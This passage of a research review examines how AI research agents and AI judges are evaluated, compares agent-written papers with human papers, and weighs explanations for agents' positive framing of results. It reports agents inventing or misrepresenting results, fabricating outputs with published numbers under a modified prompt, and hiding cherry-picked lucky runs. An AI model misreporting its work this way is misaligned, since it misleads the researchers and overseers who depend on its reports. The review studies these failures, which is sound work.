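The count of 114 failures comes from one AI judge, which was also one of the nine agents under test. It judged each paper four times, and all four verdicts agreed on 90% of individual checks, but it could have made the same mistake each time.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and rubric. It passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed 6. The two agreed on 22 papers. Of the other eight, Claude passed seven and the original judge passed one.

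A split as uneven as seven to one would occur by chance about 7% of the time if neither judge were more lenient. The individual checks give clearer evidence, because the new judge failed 5.4 percentage points fewer of them per paper (p = 0.014). The 30 papers deliberately included some that had originally passed, so 12 of 30 does not estimate the pass rate for the whole benchmark.

Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, more in papers by Anthropic's and the most in papers by agents using openly available models. An Anthropic model also ranked OpenAI's agents first, so it is less likely that the original ranking was simply a judge favouring its own company. The new judge was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference between companies was not statistically significant. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the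 model may not be the only reason they disagreed.

In the earlier work by Chen and colleagues, changing the judge even reversed a ranking. A Gemini judge gave an average score of 5.0 to The AI Scientist's second version and 2.2 to the pipeline that used Claude Code. A Claude judge gave them 3.5 and 5.7, respectively.

The two judges disagreed on 438 individual checks across the 30 papers, and nobody has settled which judge was right. A benchmark can reduce its dependence on the judge by publishing the evidence for each failure, as *Into the Unknown* does. A reader who doubts that an agent trained for 320 passes instead of 400 can then count the passes in the log.

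## Comparison with papers written by people

Zhang and colleagues judged about half of their 117 AI-written papers to be underpowered. They did not inspect any human-written papers in the same way, so we can't tell whether agents report their experiments worse than people do.

The answer also depends on whether we compare AI-written papers with the *human norm* or with *human practice*. The norm is what guidelines call for, such as error bars on the experiments behind a paper's main claims, and practice is what people's papers contain. If 16% of the human papers on a subject reported uncertainty and 40% of the AI-written ones did, the agents would report it much more often than people do, but most of their papers would still not meet the norm.

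### What human papers report

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That percentage is approximate, because when the team had 46 of the papers reviewed twice, the average agreement across all questions, corrected for chance, was 0.52.

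Rates were higher, though still well below the norm, in research on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, drew a random sample of 101 such papers from 2019 to 2023, and two people read each one:

| Practice | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported how much scores varied, if the experiment involved repetition | 32 of 83 | 39% |
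| Used significance tests | 46 of 101 | 46% |
| Corrected for multiple tests, if they used significance tests | 28 of 46 | 61% |
| Linked to their code | 19 of 101 | 19% |

The median number of tests was 24, which would give a 71% chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent and the methods equally good. Eighteen of the papers did not correct for multiple testing. The audit also found that researchers most often ran the whole validation procedure only once, in 26 studies, while six studies ran it 100 times. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports that single runs are common in work on language models too.

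Researchers sometimes omit error bars even when they have the data to compute them. In the checklist for *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026), the authors answered "No" on error bars, although they had run three seeds. An agent that printed all three scores would have reported more. Their explanation mentions both averages over the seeds and the best result across them. Readers need to know which of the two a table contains, because the best of three runs that differ only in seed is expected to be 0.85 standard deviations above the average.

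Older surveys found similar gaps. *NIPS* (2018), a review of papers that proposed new algorithms, found confidence intervals in 32% of them and formal tests against a suitable baseline in 3%. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) searched 194 papers from the ICLR 2017 conference and found the phrase "confidence interval" in 11 of them. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites a survey of 400 papers from two other AI conferences, in which no paper documented everything needed to reproduce the work. These figures don't form a trend, because each survey used different papers and definitions. A search for "confidence interval", for example, misses a paper that gives only standard deviations.

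#### Limitations and negative findings

Papers written by people now nearly always discuss their limitations if the conference requires it. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, studied papers from ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language technology. Fewer than 10% had a limitations section before it became mandatory in late 2022, but every paper at EMNLP 2025 had one.

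The team then used a language model to classify the statements in these sections. In 90 papers from 2025 (1.4%), the section stated no limitations, and some of these sections offered only plans for future work. Authors also softened limitations by putting claims of strong performance just before them. When the statement before a limitation was of another kind, it was a claim of strong performance 17.5% of the time, compared with 11.8% if the order had been random. Before an admission of poor results, the share was 23.3%. Papers written by people therefore also contain vague and softened limitations.

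Negative results are much harder to find. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results, 220 (94.8%) gave only positive ones, 12 gave both, and none gave only negative ones. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites the same review as finding that 93% of 82 articles claimed to beat traditional methods, and that 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

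#### When rules change practice

The jump in limitations sections suggests that a strict rule can get researchers to follow the norm. The record of reproducibility checklists is more mixed. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check 56,800 papers from five AI conferences for seven kinds of documentation. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, but the rise began before any of the conferences had a checklist.

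Before NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2019, the share of its papers that described their hardware grew by 0.8 percentage points a year. Afterward, it grew by 11.7 points a year. A checklist may work best for details that authors can add in one sentence. The study's seven items did not include error bars or seeds, so it can't show whether reporting of uncertainty also improved.

### A blinded comparison with human preprints

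*A Society of AI Scientists*, the study of 936 agents described earlier, compared some of the agents' papers directly with human ones. According to Maier, it matched 202 agent studies with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models read the full texts, with author information removed, and scored them on ten-point scales:

| Quality | Agents' average lead over human preprints, in points |
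|---|---|
| Claim calibration (whether claims match the evidence) | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Reproducibility detail | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured pipeline for replications. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human preprints, but the difference was not statistically significant. An overall average can obscure this kind of difference between laboratories. For example, if half of the agent papers came from the first laboratory and the other half scored the same as the human preprints, the first laboratory's papers would need a lead of about 4 points to produce an average lead of 2.

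The result is therefore better evidence about that pipeline than about research agents in general. Replications may also be easier to do rigorously than the new work proposed in many human preprints, because the original study has already set the question and much of the method.

Short accounts of the study can mislead. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) opens by reporting that the agents "produced more rigorous scientific research than humans", which doesn't hold for 34 of the 35 laboratories. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, attributes the scores to "raters", which readers could take to mean people.

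#### What the judges could not check

The two judges saw only the text of each paper, so they could give an invented standard deviation as much credit for rigour as a real one. Elsewhere in the project, all 21 configurations of text-only AI judges failed a simple check that used text with its words scrambled. If the two Gemini judges had the same weakness, even a two-point lead would be hard to interpret.

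The high score for claim calibration also seems inconsistent with other findings on the same agents. About 68% of their abstracts with null results treated a non-significant difference as proof of no effect, and their journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of submissions. Human preprints may be even worse, or the judges may have rewarded cautious wording without checking whether the conclusion followed. Matching counts for human preprints would help to decide between these explanations, but Maier does not give them.

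The agents' papers looked worse when a guest editor at their journal turned 276 criticisms by referees into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms rated major, 77 were serious enough to overturn a study's main conclusion, as were 24 of the 120 rated minor. Referees had already questioned these conclusions, so the rates don't apply to all the agents' papers. To show whether conclusions in human preprints fail as often, the editor would have to test criticisms of those preprints in the same way.

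### ResearchArena's human baseline

Zhang and colleagues' ResearchArena also included papers written by people, but only in the manuscript-only part of the study. Stanford's automated reviewer scored 100 accepted and 100 rejected ICLR 2025 papers on the same scale as the AI-written ones. The reviewer gives no accept-or-reject decision, so the team read each review and labelled it as favouring acceptance or not.

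| Papers | Number | Average score (standard deviation) | Reviews favouring acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, accepted | 100 | 5.59 (0.59) | 76% |
| ICLR, rejected | 100 | 5.34 (0.75) | 52% |
| Claude Code | 39 | 5.45 (0.70) | 41% |
| Codex | 39 | 4.93 (0.85) | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 39 | 4.24 (0.84) | 5% |

ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions. Weighting the accepted and rejected human papers accordingly gives an average score of 5.42, almost the same as Claude Code's 5.45. But the reviewer barely distinguished the two human groups. Its averages for them differed by 0.25 points, while the human reviewers' averages differed by 1.52 (6.54 against 5.02). If the reviewer's scores follow a bell curve, it would score a random accepted paper above a random rejected one only about 60% of the time.

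Human reviewers have an advantage in this comparison because their scores helped decide which papers ICLR accepted. Even so, a reviewer whose scores for accepted and rejected papers differ so little can't place Claude Code's papers precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between Claude Code and the typical submission is about −0.2 to 0.3 points, wider than the gap between accepted and rejected papers.

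The reviewer scored the two groups equally, but its written reviews favoured acceptance for 41% of Claude Code's papers, compared with about 60% of the human-written ICLR submissions after the same weighting.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI-written papers remain far below human work once reviewers and inspectors can see the files, but nobody in the study looked at the files behind the human papers. Claude Code's average score fell by 0.85 points when reviewers also saw code and logs, and the human average might have fallen too. The agents also worked under different conditions, with a single graphics processor for their main experiments and five of their 13 fields outside machine learning.

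### Finished human work against everything an agent produced

A comparison can mislead even if the raters make no mistakes, because people don't write up every project. Suppose people and agents each start 100 projects, and 30 in each group beat the strongest baseline. The people post papers on 27 of their 30 successes and 9 of their 70 failures, while the agents post all 100.

| | Human projects | Human papers | Agent projects | AI-written papers |
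|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the baseline | 30 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Did not | 70 | 9 | 70 | 70 |
| Success rate | 30% | 75% | 30% | 30% |

In the example, both groups did equally well at research and every paper is accurate, but 70% of the agents' papers report a failure and only 25% of the human papers do. A reader would wrongly conclude that people are much better at research, and might also conclude that agents are more honest. For the same reason, comparing the society's low rate of supported hypotheses (22.6%) with the nearly all-positive abstracts on fluid flow doesn't measure how much more candid agents are than people.

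*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a comparison from psychology that gives an idea of how strong this filter can be. In it, 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, against 44% of 71 *Registered Reports*, which journals commit to publishing before anyone knows the results. The ratio of positive to negative results was therefore 24 in standard papers and about 0.8 in Registered Reports, roughly a thirtyfold difference. Some of this difference may arise because the two groups tested different kinds of hypotheses, and some because researchers presented weak results as positive in standard papers.

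The same problem affects another comparison in the society study. It concerned continual learning, in which a model must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The researchers compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers accepted by major conferences. Among the human papers, 76% proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 11% of the agent studies.

Selection alone could explain this gap only if a successful human project were about 26 times as likely as a failed one to become an accepted paper. That is strong selection, but the psychology figures suggest selection at least as strong. Selection is probably not the whole explanation, because most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem without proposing a fix.

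Selection can also favour the agents. Trehan and Chopra tried four ideas and published the one that succeeded, so comparing that paper with a typical human submission would make their agents look better than they were. A comparison should apply the same selection to both groups of papers or to neither.

### How to make the comparison fair

A fair comparison would have to meet several conditions at once:

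| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The same questions | One group gets easier problems, such as replications |
| The same computing and time | One group can afford more seeds |
| The same venue rules | A page limit or mandatory section changes what one group reports |
| Blinded raters | Raters judge the author instead of the paper |
| Run records for both groups | Auditors find faults only where they can look |
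| Every attempt, published or not | Failures disappear from one group |

The shadow evaluations in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* nearly met the first condition, since the agents worked on the central questions of unpublished human papers. But the graders had written those papers and knew that an AI had written the others. To blind the raters, an editor could put all the papers into one template and remove obvious clues to their origin. The raters could then guess whether a person or an AI wrote each one. If they were right much more than half the time, the blinding failed.

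The organisers should also set the scoring rules before anyone reads a paper. In *Into the Unknown*, scientists wrote their requirements in advance, and the verdicts based on them matched all 41 expert judgments on whether a paper had pursued the requested direction. AI judges can still apply such rules inconsistently. When two AI judges graded 52 papers four times each, GPT-6-Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%.

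AI judges can also be too generous. When the shadow-evaluation agents reviewed their own papers, they mostly gave a "Weak Reject", while the human experts rejected the papers outright. Human experts should therefore score at least a sample of papers from both groups.

#### Records from both groups

Equal access to run records may be the hardest condition to meet. Agents often leave detailed logs, while a human team may keep only the final version of its code. Auditors would then find more contradictions in the agents' papers partly because they had more to check. Many human papers would probably fail the checks in *Into the Unknown* that require a timestamped plan and training logs for each seed.

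Published code is only a partial substitute for experiment logs, because it rarely includes abandoned runs and may not work. *ReproRepo* (2026) collected 7,553 reproducibility problems that users had reported in the code for 1,149 accepted machine learning papers. The other papers in its pool of 12,686 aren't necessarily free of problems, since users can only report faults in code they have tried. The human and AI groups should both keep automatic logs from the first day instead of relying on published code.

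Auditors also need to apply the same rule to human-written and AI-written papers when they can't reproduce a result. When Dong and colleagues audited conference papers, most unsuccessful checks required no action from the authors. If auditors excused a missing dataset in a human-written paper but counted it as a fault in an AI-written one, the comparison would be biased even if the records were complete.

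#### Unpublished attempts and sample size

To include failures, the organisers could register every project when it starts and require a short report at the end, even if the team or agent gave up. People who know that auditors will read their logs may report more carefully than usual, so such a study would measure human practice at its best. The surveys of published papers would be a better guide to everyday practice.

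The study would also need enough papers. Suppose 40% of one group's papers and 60% of the other's have adequate error bars. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level, the number of papers needed in each group is:

n = 2.80² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² = 94

The 94 papers in the AI-written half would cost less than $1,000 in total if they were similar to ResearchArena's, which cost about $9 each. Larger experiments would cost far more. The human half might take 94 teams several months each. The organisers could save money by recruiting teams that are about to start a project anyway and giving agents the same questions. But those teams would have picked questions that suited them, so agents should choose the questions for half of the pairs.

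## Where positive framing comes from

People publish far more successes than failures, and language models learn to write papers partly from published ones. Research agents may therefore have learned from human papers to present results as more successful than the data support, a habit called *positive framing*. But developers also train models to please users, prompt agents to write acceptable papers and use automated reviewers to choose drafts. Agents also sometimes overlook a failure altogether. Any of these could produce the same optimistic abstract.

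The remedy for positive framing depends on its cause. If models learned it from the literature, developers need to collect records of failed experiments and retrain the models, but if it comes from a prompt, they can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon.

### From published papers to an agent's report

The argument that positive framing comes from the published literature has three premises, each with weaker evidence than the one before: papers over-represent successes, models learn this pattern, and the pattern shapes the reports they write.

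Researchers have measured the bias toward positive results in several sciences. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites an analysis of more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007, in which the share reporting positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. It also cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, which found that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of their null results. Machine learning has fewer such measurements, though the review of fluid-flow research described earlier is one. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, but it infers this from general incentives, such as the risk of rejection and the lack of citations.

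Whether models absorb the pattern is less certain. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* treats this as a hypothesis and proposes a test. Researchers would give a model only the information available at the start of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and ask how likely each was to succeed. If 30% of the trials succeeded but the model's forecasts averaged 60%, the model would be overestimating how often experiments work.

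Even that result would not show whether the last premise is true, because a model that predicts success before an experiment might still write an accurate report once it has the scores. To support that premise, researchers would have to show that changing the literature a model was trained on changes how it describes the same results.

### The null result gap

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, turns the argument into a formula. The *null result gap* is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or hold up when someone repeats the study. For psychology, the calculation is:

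0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56

The 0.36 comes from a project that repeated 100 psychology studies and replicated the results of about 36% of them. The 0.92 is Chauhan's assumption. The paper also gives rough estimates of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

A large gap shows that many published successes are unreliable. Despite its name, the gap does not measure how many null results are missing. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, find that 100 work and publish only those. If all 100 replicate, the gap is 1 − 1 = 0, although the literature lacks 900 failures. For a model that learns from published results, unreliable successes are a different problem from missing failures.

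Chauhan then argues that a research agent can make the bias 2.18 times as strong. This figure is the product of three assumed multipliers:

| Stage | Multiplier | Some of the evidence that Chauhan cites |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searches the literature | 1.4 | Researchers were 40 percentage points more likely to publish strong results than null ones |
| It summarises what it found | 1.3 | Language models' summaries overgeneralised scientific claims in 26% to 73% of cases |
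| An AI judge evaluates the work | 1.2 | GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first in about 30% of comparisons |

None of these findings measures how strongly an agent favours positive results. The publication figure covers what people publish, not what a search returns, although Chauhan adds that searches can miss negative findings because abstracts often omit them. A judge's preference for the first answer doesn't depend on whether that answer reports a success. Chauhan describes the multipliers as first-order estimates, not measurements of a working system.

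In the paper's example of smaller multipliers, 1.1 at every stage still amplifies the bias by a factor of 1.33. But the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the model can't show a reduction. The automated reviewers in Zhang and colleagues' study gave credit for openly reported negative results, which suggests that the multiplier for evaluation could be below 1. If it were 0.5, the product would be 1.4 × 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.91, and the agent would slightly weaken the bias.

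None of the three fields is machine learning, and Chauhan does not claim that they represent all of science. Even so, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that "preliminary studies have confirmed" that the gap biases current AI scientists towards positive findings. They cite only *Dead Science Walking* for this, which did not test any AI scientists and so can't confirm it.

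### Few predictions of "no effect"

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured part of the pattern directly in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. The paper is another version of the study, described earlier, in which 26 models proposed hypotheses for preprints outside machine learning. The 6,749 scientists who took part rated the models' ideas, but the team used a program to classify each hypothesis and measure how often the models predicted null results.

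In Bao and colleagues' study, nearly all the models proposed null hypotheses for fewer than 0.4% of papers, less than half the human rate, though the abstract states that no class of model "spontaneously proposes null hypotheses". Bao and colleagues suggest that models rarely propose null results because researchers rarely publish them.

The prompt's request for "publishable" hypotheses is another possible cause, and later training is a third. Bao and colleagues compared three *base models*, which have learned only to continue text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. The further-trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3B proposed 71.1% and 91.0% fewer null hypotheses than their base models, while the one for OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more. The team found no consistent pattern. But for Qwen and Ministral, most of the shortage appeared after the models had learned from the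 literature, so it is hard to explain by the literature alone.

#### Proposing an idea and reporting a result

An agent proposes a hypothesis before it has results and reports on it afterward, so optimism in its proposals need not carry over to its reports. Human authors predicted no effect in only 0.8% of the preprints, but Bao and colleagues found a statement of no effect, relationship or difference in 26% of abstracts in medicine and 23% in social science. The samples and measures differ, but people evidently report many more null results than they predict.

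The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* dropped attractive claims when the results contradicted them. Subordinate agents invented or misrepresented a result five times, but the agent in charge, which had been told to double-check their work, caught and corrected all five errors before the final draft.

Agents may also have learned from human papers to mistakenly treat non-significant findings as showing no effect. Bao and colleagues cite a study of three leading psychology journals that found this mistake in 72% of the non-significant findings reported in abstracts. In the society of 936 agents, 68% of abstracts with null results contained the same mistake. The similar rates could be a coincidence, but the mistake is clearly common in the kind of text that models learn from.

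#### The trend since ChatGPT

Bao and colleagues also examined about 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with no null statement had been falling, but it rose sharply in both fields after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The rise was larger in medicine, where research involving AI is more common.

The timing is consistent with an effect of AI but does not prove one. The team did not identify which authors had used a language model, and research may have changed in other ways over the same years. For example, if more researchers began using large datasets, more of their tests would reach statistical significance. A program that analyzes only abstracts also misses null results reported elsewhere in a paper.

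To test one possible cause, the team had Claude Opus 5.5 polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019 without changing their content. The rate of null statements stayed the same, so polishing alone is unlikely to explain the trend. But a model that drafts an abstract from raw results has more freedom to leave things out.

### Rival explanations

#### Training that rewards pleasing answers

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings can reward agreement over accuracy. An agent trained this way might try to please researchers by telling them that their idea worked. Developers who train agents to do research face a related problem. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) argues that rewarding only positive findings may lead to false progress, while rewarding positive and negative findings alike dilutes the training signal.

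Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, tested how a model describes fixed results when the request changes. They wrote four statistical summaries: a real effect, an apparent effect that vanished after accounting for the length of the responses, a precise null result and an imprecise one. They combined each summary with four prompts and collected 30 responses to each combination, or 480 in total. An AI judge then compared each response with the correct interpretation. These are the shares that got the facts wrong:

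| Results | Neutral prompt | "Be completely honest" | "Find any sign of significance" | "Be brutally critical" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Apparent effect that vanished | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Precise null | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Imprecise null | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The column headings paraphrase much longer prompts. Only 5 of the 480 responses presented a result as more positive than the data allowed. The 100% figure mostly reflects a different mistake: the model was too confident that there was no effect when the study was too small to tell. Tone was easier to change. When the prompt asked for signs of significance, 90% of responses to the precise null had a slanted tone, although none got the facts wrong.

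If the literature or training to please had given the model a strong habit of misreporting failures, it should have misreported them under the neutral prompt. But the model worked from a clean summary, which is easier than writing a paper from a folder of logs. The study also used only one summary for each kind of result, so 30 responses show how consistently the model described that summary, not how it would describe others.

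#### Instructions to produce an acceptable paper

An agent may overstate a result because it was prompted to write a convincing paper. ResearchArena's agents received writing guidelines that describe a paper as a story that includes "evidence it works". But they also received guidelines for experiments that call negative results with good analysis "valuable".

Instructions can lead an agent to abandon a correct report of failure. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), agents re-ran published analyses. A modified prompt instructed them to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to those in the original paper. With this prompt, the share of tasks Codex failed to execute fell from 17.8% to 0.5%, partly because it persisted through errors. But the prompt also led both agents in the study to invent outputs for an analysis they had correctly judged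 impossible to complete, filling the gaps with numbers from the published paper.

Agents can also resist this kind of pressure when the request is obvious. Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues, in which two coding agents analysed four political science datasets with null or nearly null results. The agents refused direct requests for significant results on the grounds that this would be scientific misconduct. When the prompt instead presented the search for such results as a way to report uncertainty, they tried many versions of the analysis and produced inflated estimates. How much a prompt distorts a report may therefore depend on whether the agent recognises what it is being asked to do.

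#### Automated reviewers that favour success

If a reviewer scores successes higher, an agent that revises its paper to raise the score will drift towards positive framing, and so will a system that selects among drafts by score. The evidence that reviewers do this is mixed. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers favoured papers written by language models over papers by people. With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, the models' papers averaged 5.77 and the human papers 5.44. Two people then judged each of the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers most favoured the model's paper. They preferred the human paper 17 times and the model's paper 10 times, with three ties.

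A split of 17 to 10 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so it is weak evidence that people disagree with the AI reviewers. The comparison is also about who wrote the paper, not whether it reports a success, so the reviewers may just have preferred the models' prose.

Some other reviewers have rewarded openness about failure, as in ResearchArena, while others have penalised papers for disclosing a limitation, as in the agents' own journal. Researchers would need to test each reviewer on matched papers with positive and negative results before attributing positive framing to it.

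#### Failure to notice

An agent can also describe a failed experiment as a success because it ignored the result. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, with tasks such as identifying chemicals and working out hidden circuits. In 68% of the reasoning records, the agent gathered evidence and then ignored it, and in only 26% did it revise a belief in response to contrary evidence.

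The agents did not write papers, and they ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are much weaker than current models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the reasoning records, including its own. The rate of ignored evidence was highest in routine workflows (82%), where skipping an intermediate result may do little harm, and was 60% in tasks that required testing hypotheses.

In the same study, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in task success, and the software around the model for 1.5%. The calculation covered only whether agents solved the task, so it doesn't show how much prompts affect the way agents frame the outcome.

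An agent that skips a log can miss an improvement as easily as a loss, so its errors will mostly make results look better only if it assumes success by default. That assumption could come from the literature, later training or the prompt. An agent may also notice the evidence and still not report it honestly. The agents in InnovationEval knew that they were selecting lucky runs but did not fully disclose it.

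### Evidence against a literature-only account

The three agents in ResearchArena worked on the same topics under the same guidelines, and their models had probably learned from much of the same published research. If the literature alone determined how agents write, their papers should have been fairly similar. Zhang and colleagues found large differences instead:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
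|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that propose a method | 46% | 13% | 79% |
| Empirical studies | 46% | 87% | 10% |
| Papers that introduce a benchmark | 8% | 0% | 10% |
| Titles that ask a question | 10% | 28% | 0% |
| Titles that begin with an acronym | 15% | 49% | 51% |

Kimi Code's titles typically presented a named invention, such as "DU-VPT: Decomposed Uncertainty-Guided Visual Prompt Tuning". Codex wrote titles such as "When Does Clarification Supervision Transfer to Formal Reasoning?" and often used the words "controlled", "matched", "pilot" and "negative".

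Something other than a shared literature must have contributed to these differences, but the study can't identify it. Each model ran inside its own company's coding tool, so the tool's built-in instructions could have shaped the papers as much as the model did. The companies also use different training data and post-training methods. Paper type is also only a rough guide to framing, because a paper about a named method can plainly report that the method failed, and a controlled study can overstate its findings.

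The society of 936 agents is a second reason for doubt. Negative results earned as much credit there as positive ones, and only 22.6% of studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Whatever the models had learned from the literature, it did not stop the agents from reporting many disappointing results.

Equal credit may not have been the reason, however, since there was no comparison society in which only successes earned credit. The first laboratory had a pipeline for replications, and many other studies diagnosed problems without proposing a fix, so the agents may have had less at stake in a positive result than an agent that has just invented a method. The agents may also have tested hypotheses that were unlikely to be true.

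Neither observation rules out an influence from the literature. Published papers could give all models a mild tendency towards optimism, which later training and instructions strengthen or reverse.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

To separate these explanations, researchers could give agents finished results to write up and change one possible cause at a time. The results would be folders of code, logs and scores from experiments with known outcomes, including clear gains, clear losses, precise and imprecise null results, and broken runs. Because every agent would receive the same folders, differences between the papers could not come from the experiments.

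| Explanation | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | The share of failures in the training text | Models that have read about more failures overstate results less |
| Training to please | Whether the model has had training on people's ratings | Overstatement increases after that training |
| Instructions | A request to describe the results or to write a paper that a conference will accept | Overstatement increases with the request for an acceptable paper |
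| Automated reviewers | No reviewer, or reviewers that reward different things | Drafts become more positive only when the reviewer rewards success |
| Failure to notice | Whether the agent must first answer "Did the score rise or fall?" | Overstatement falls once the agent has to check |

Asking the agent about the score would also help in interpreting individual papers. If an agent answers that accuracy fell and then writes that the method improved accuracy, the false claim must have a cause other than failing to notice the drop.

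Researchers could test whether an agent's errors favor positive results by swapping the labels of the new method and the baseline throughout a folder of results, which turns a 2-point loss into a 2-point gain. Suppose an agent writes up 100 losses and their 100 mirror images. If it reports 10 losses as gains and 10 gains as losses, it is careless. If it reports 18 losses as gains and only 2 gains as losses, it makes the same number of mistakes but has a positive bias. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that researchers can replay an agent on altered versions of its data, which makes this test much easier with agents than with people.

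The training text would be the hardest factor to vary. Researchers could continue training two copies of an open model, one on papers that mostly report successes and the other on an even mix of successes and failures. The two collections would need to match in topic, length and statistical quality. Otherwise, one copy might write better reports because its training papers were better, not because they included more failures. A null result would also be hard to interpret, since both copies would already have been trained on the existing literature and a little extra training might not outweigh that earlier training.

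Researchers comparing models before and after training on people's ratings would have to show the base models sample reports, because base models follow instructions poorly. The framing of those samples could influence the result, so both versions should get the same samples, with equal numbers of successes and failures.

People who don't know which condition produced each paper should judge its facts and tone separately, as Balani and Panda's AI judge did. Suppose a neutral prompt leads to overstatement in 10% of papers and a request for an acceptable paper leads to it in 25%. About 97 folders per prompt, each with a different set of results, would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference, by the same calculation as for the comparison with human papers. Using the same folders for both prompts would usually reduce the number needed.

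Some causes may matter only in combination. For example, an agent might overstate results only when its logs are messy and the prompt asks for a publishable paper. Researchers who change one factor at a time could miss this, so they should also test combinations, starting with prompts and reviewers, which they can change without retraining a model.
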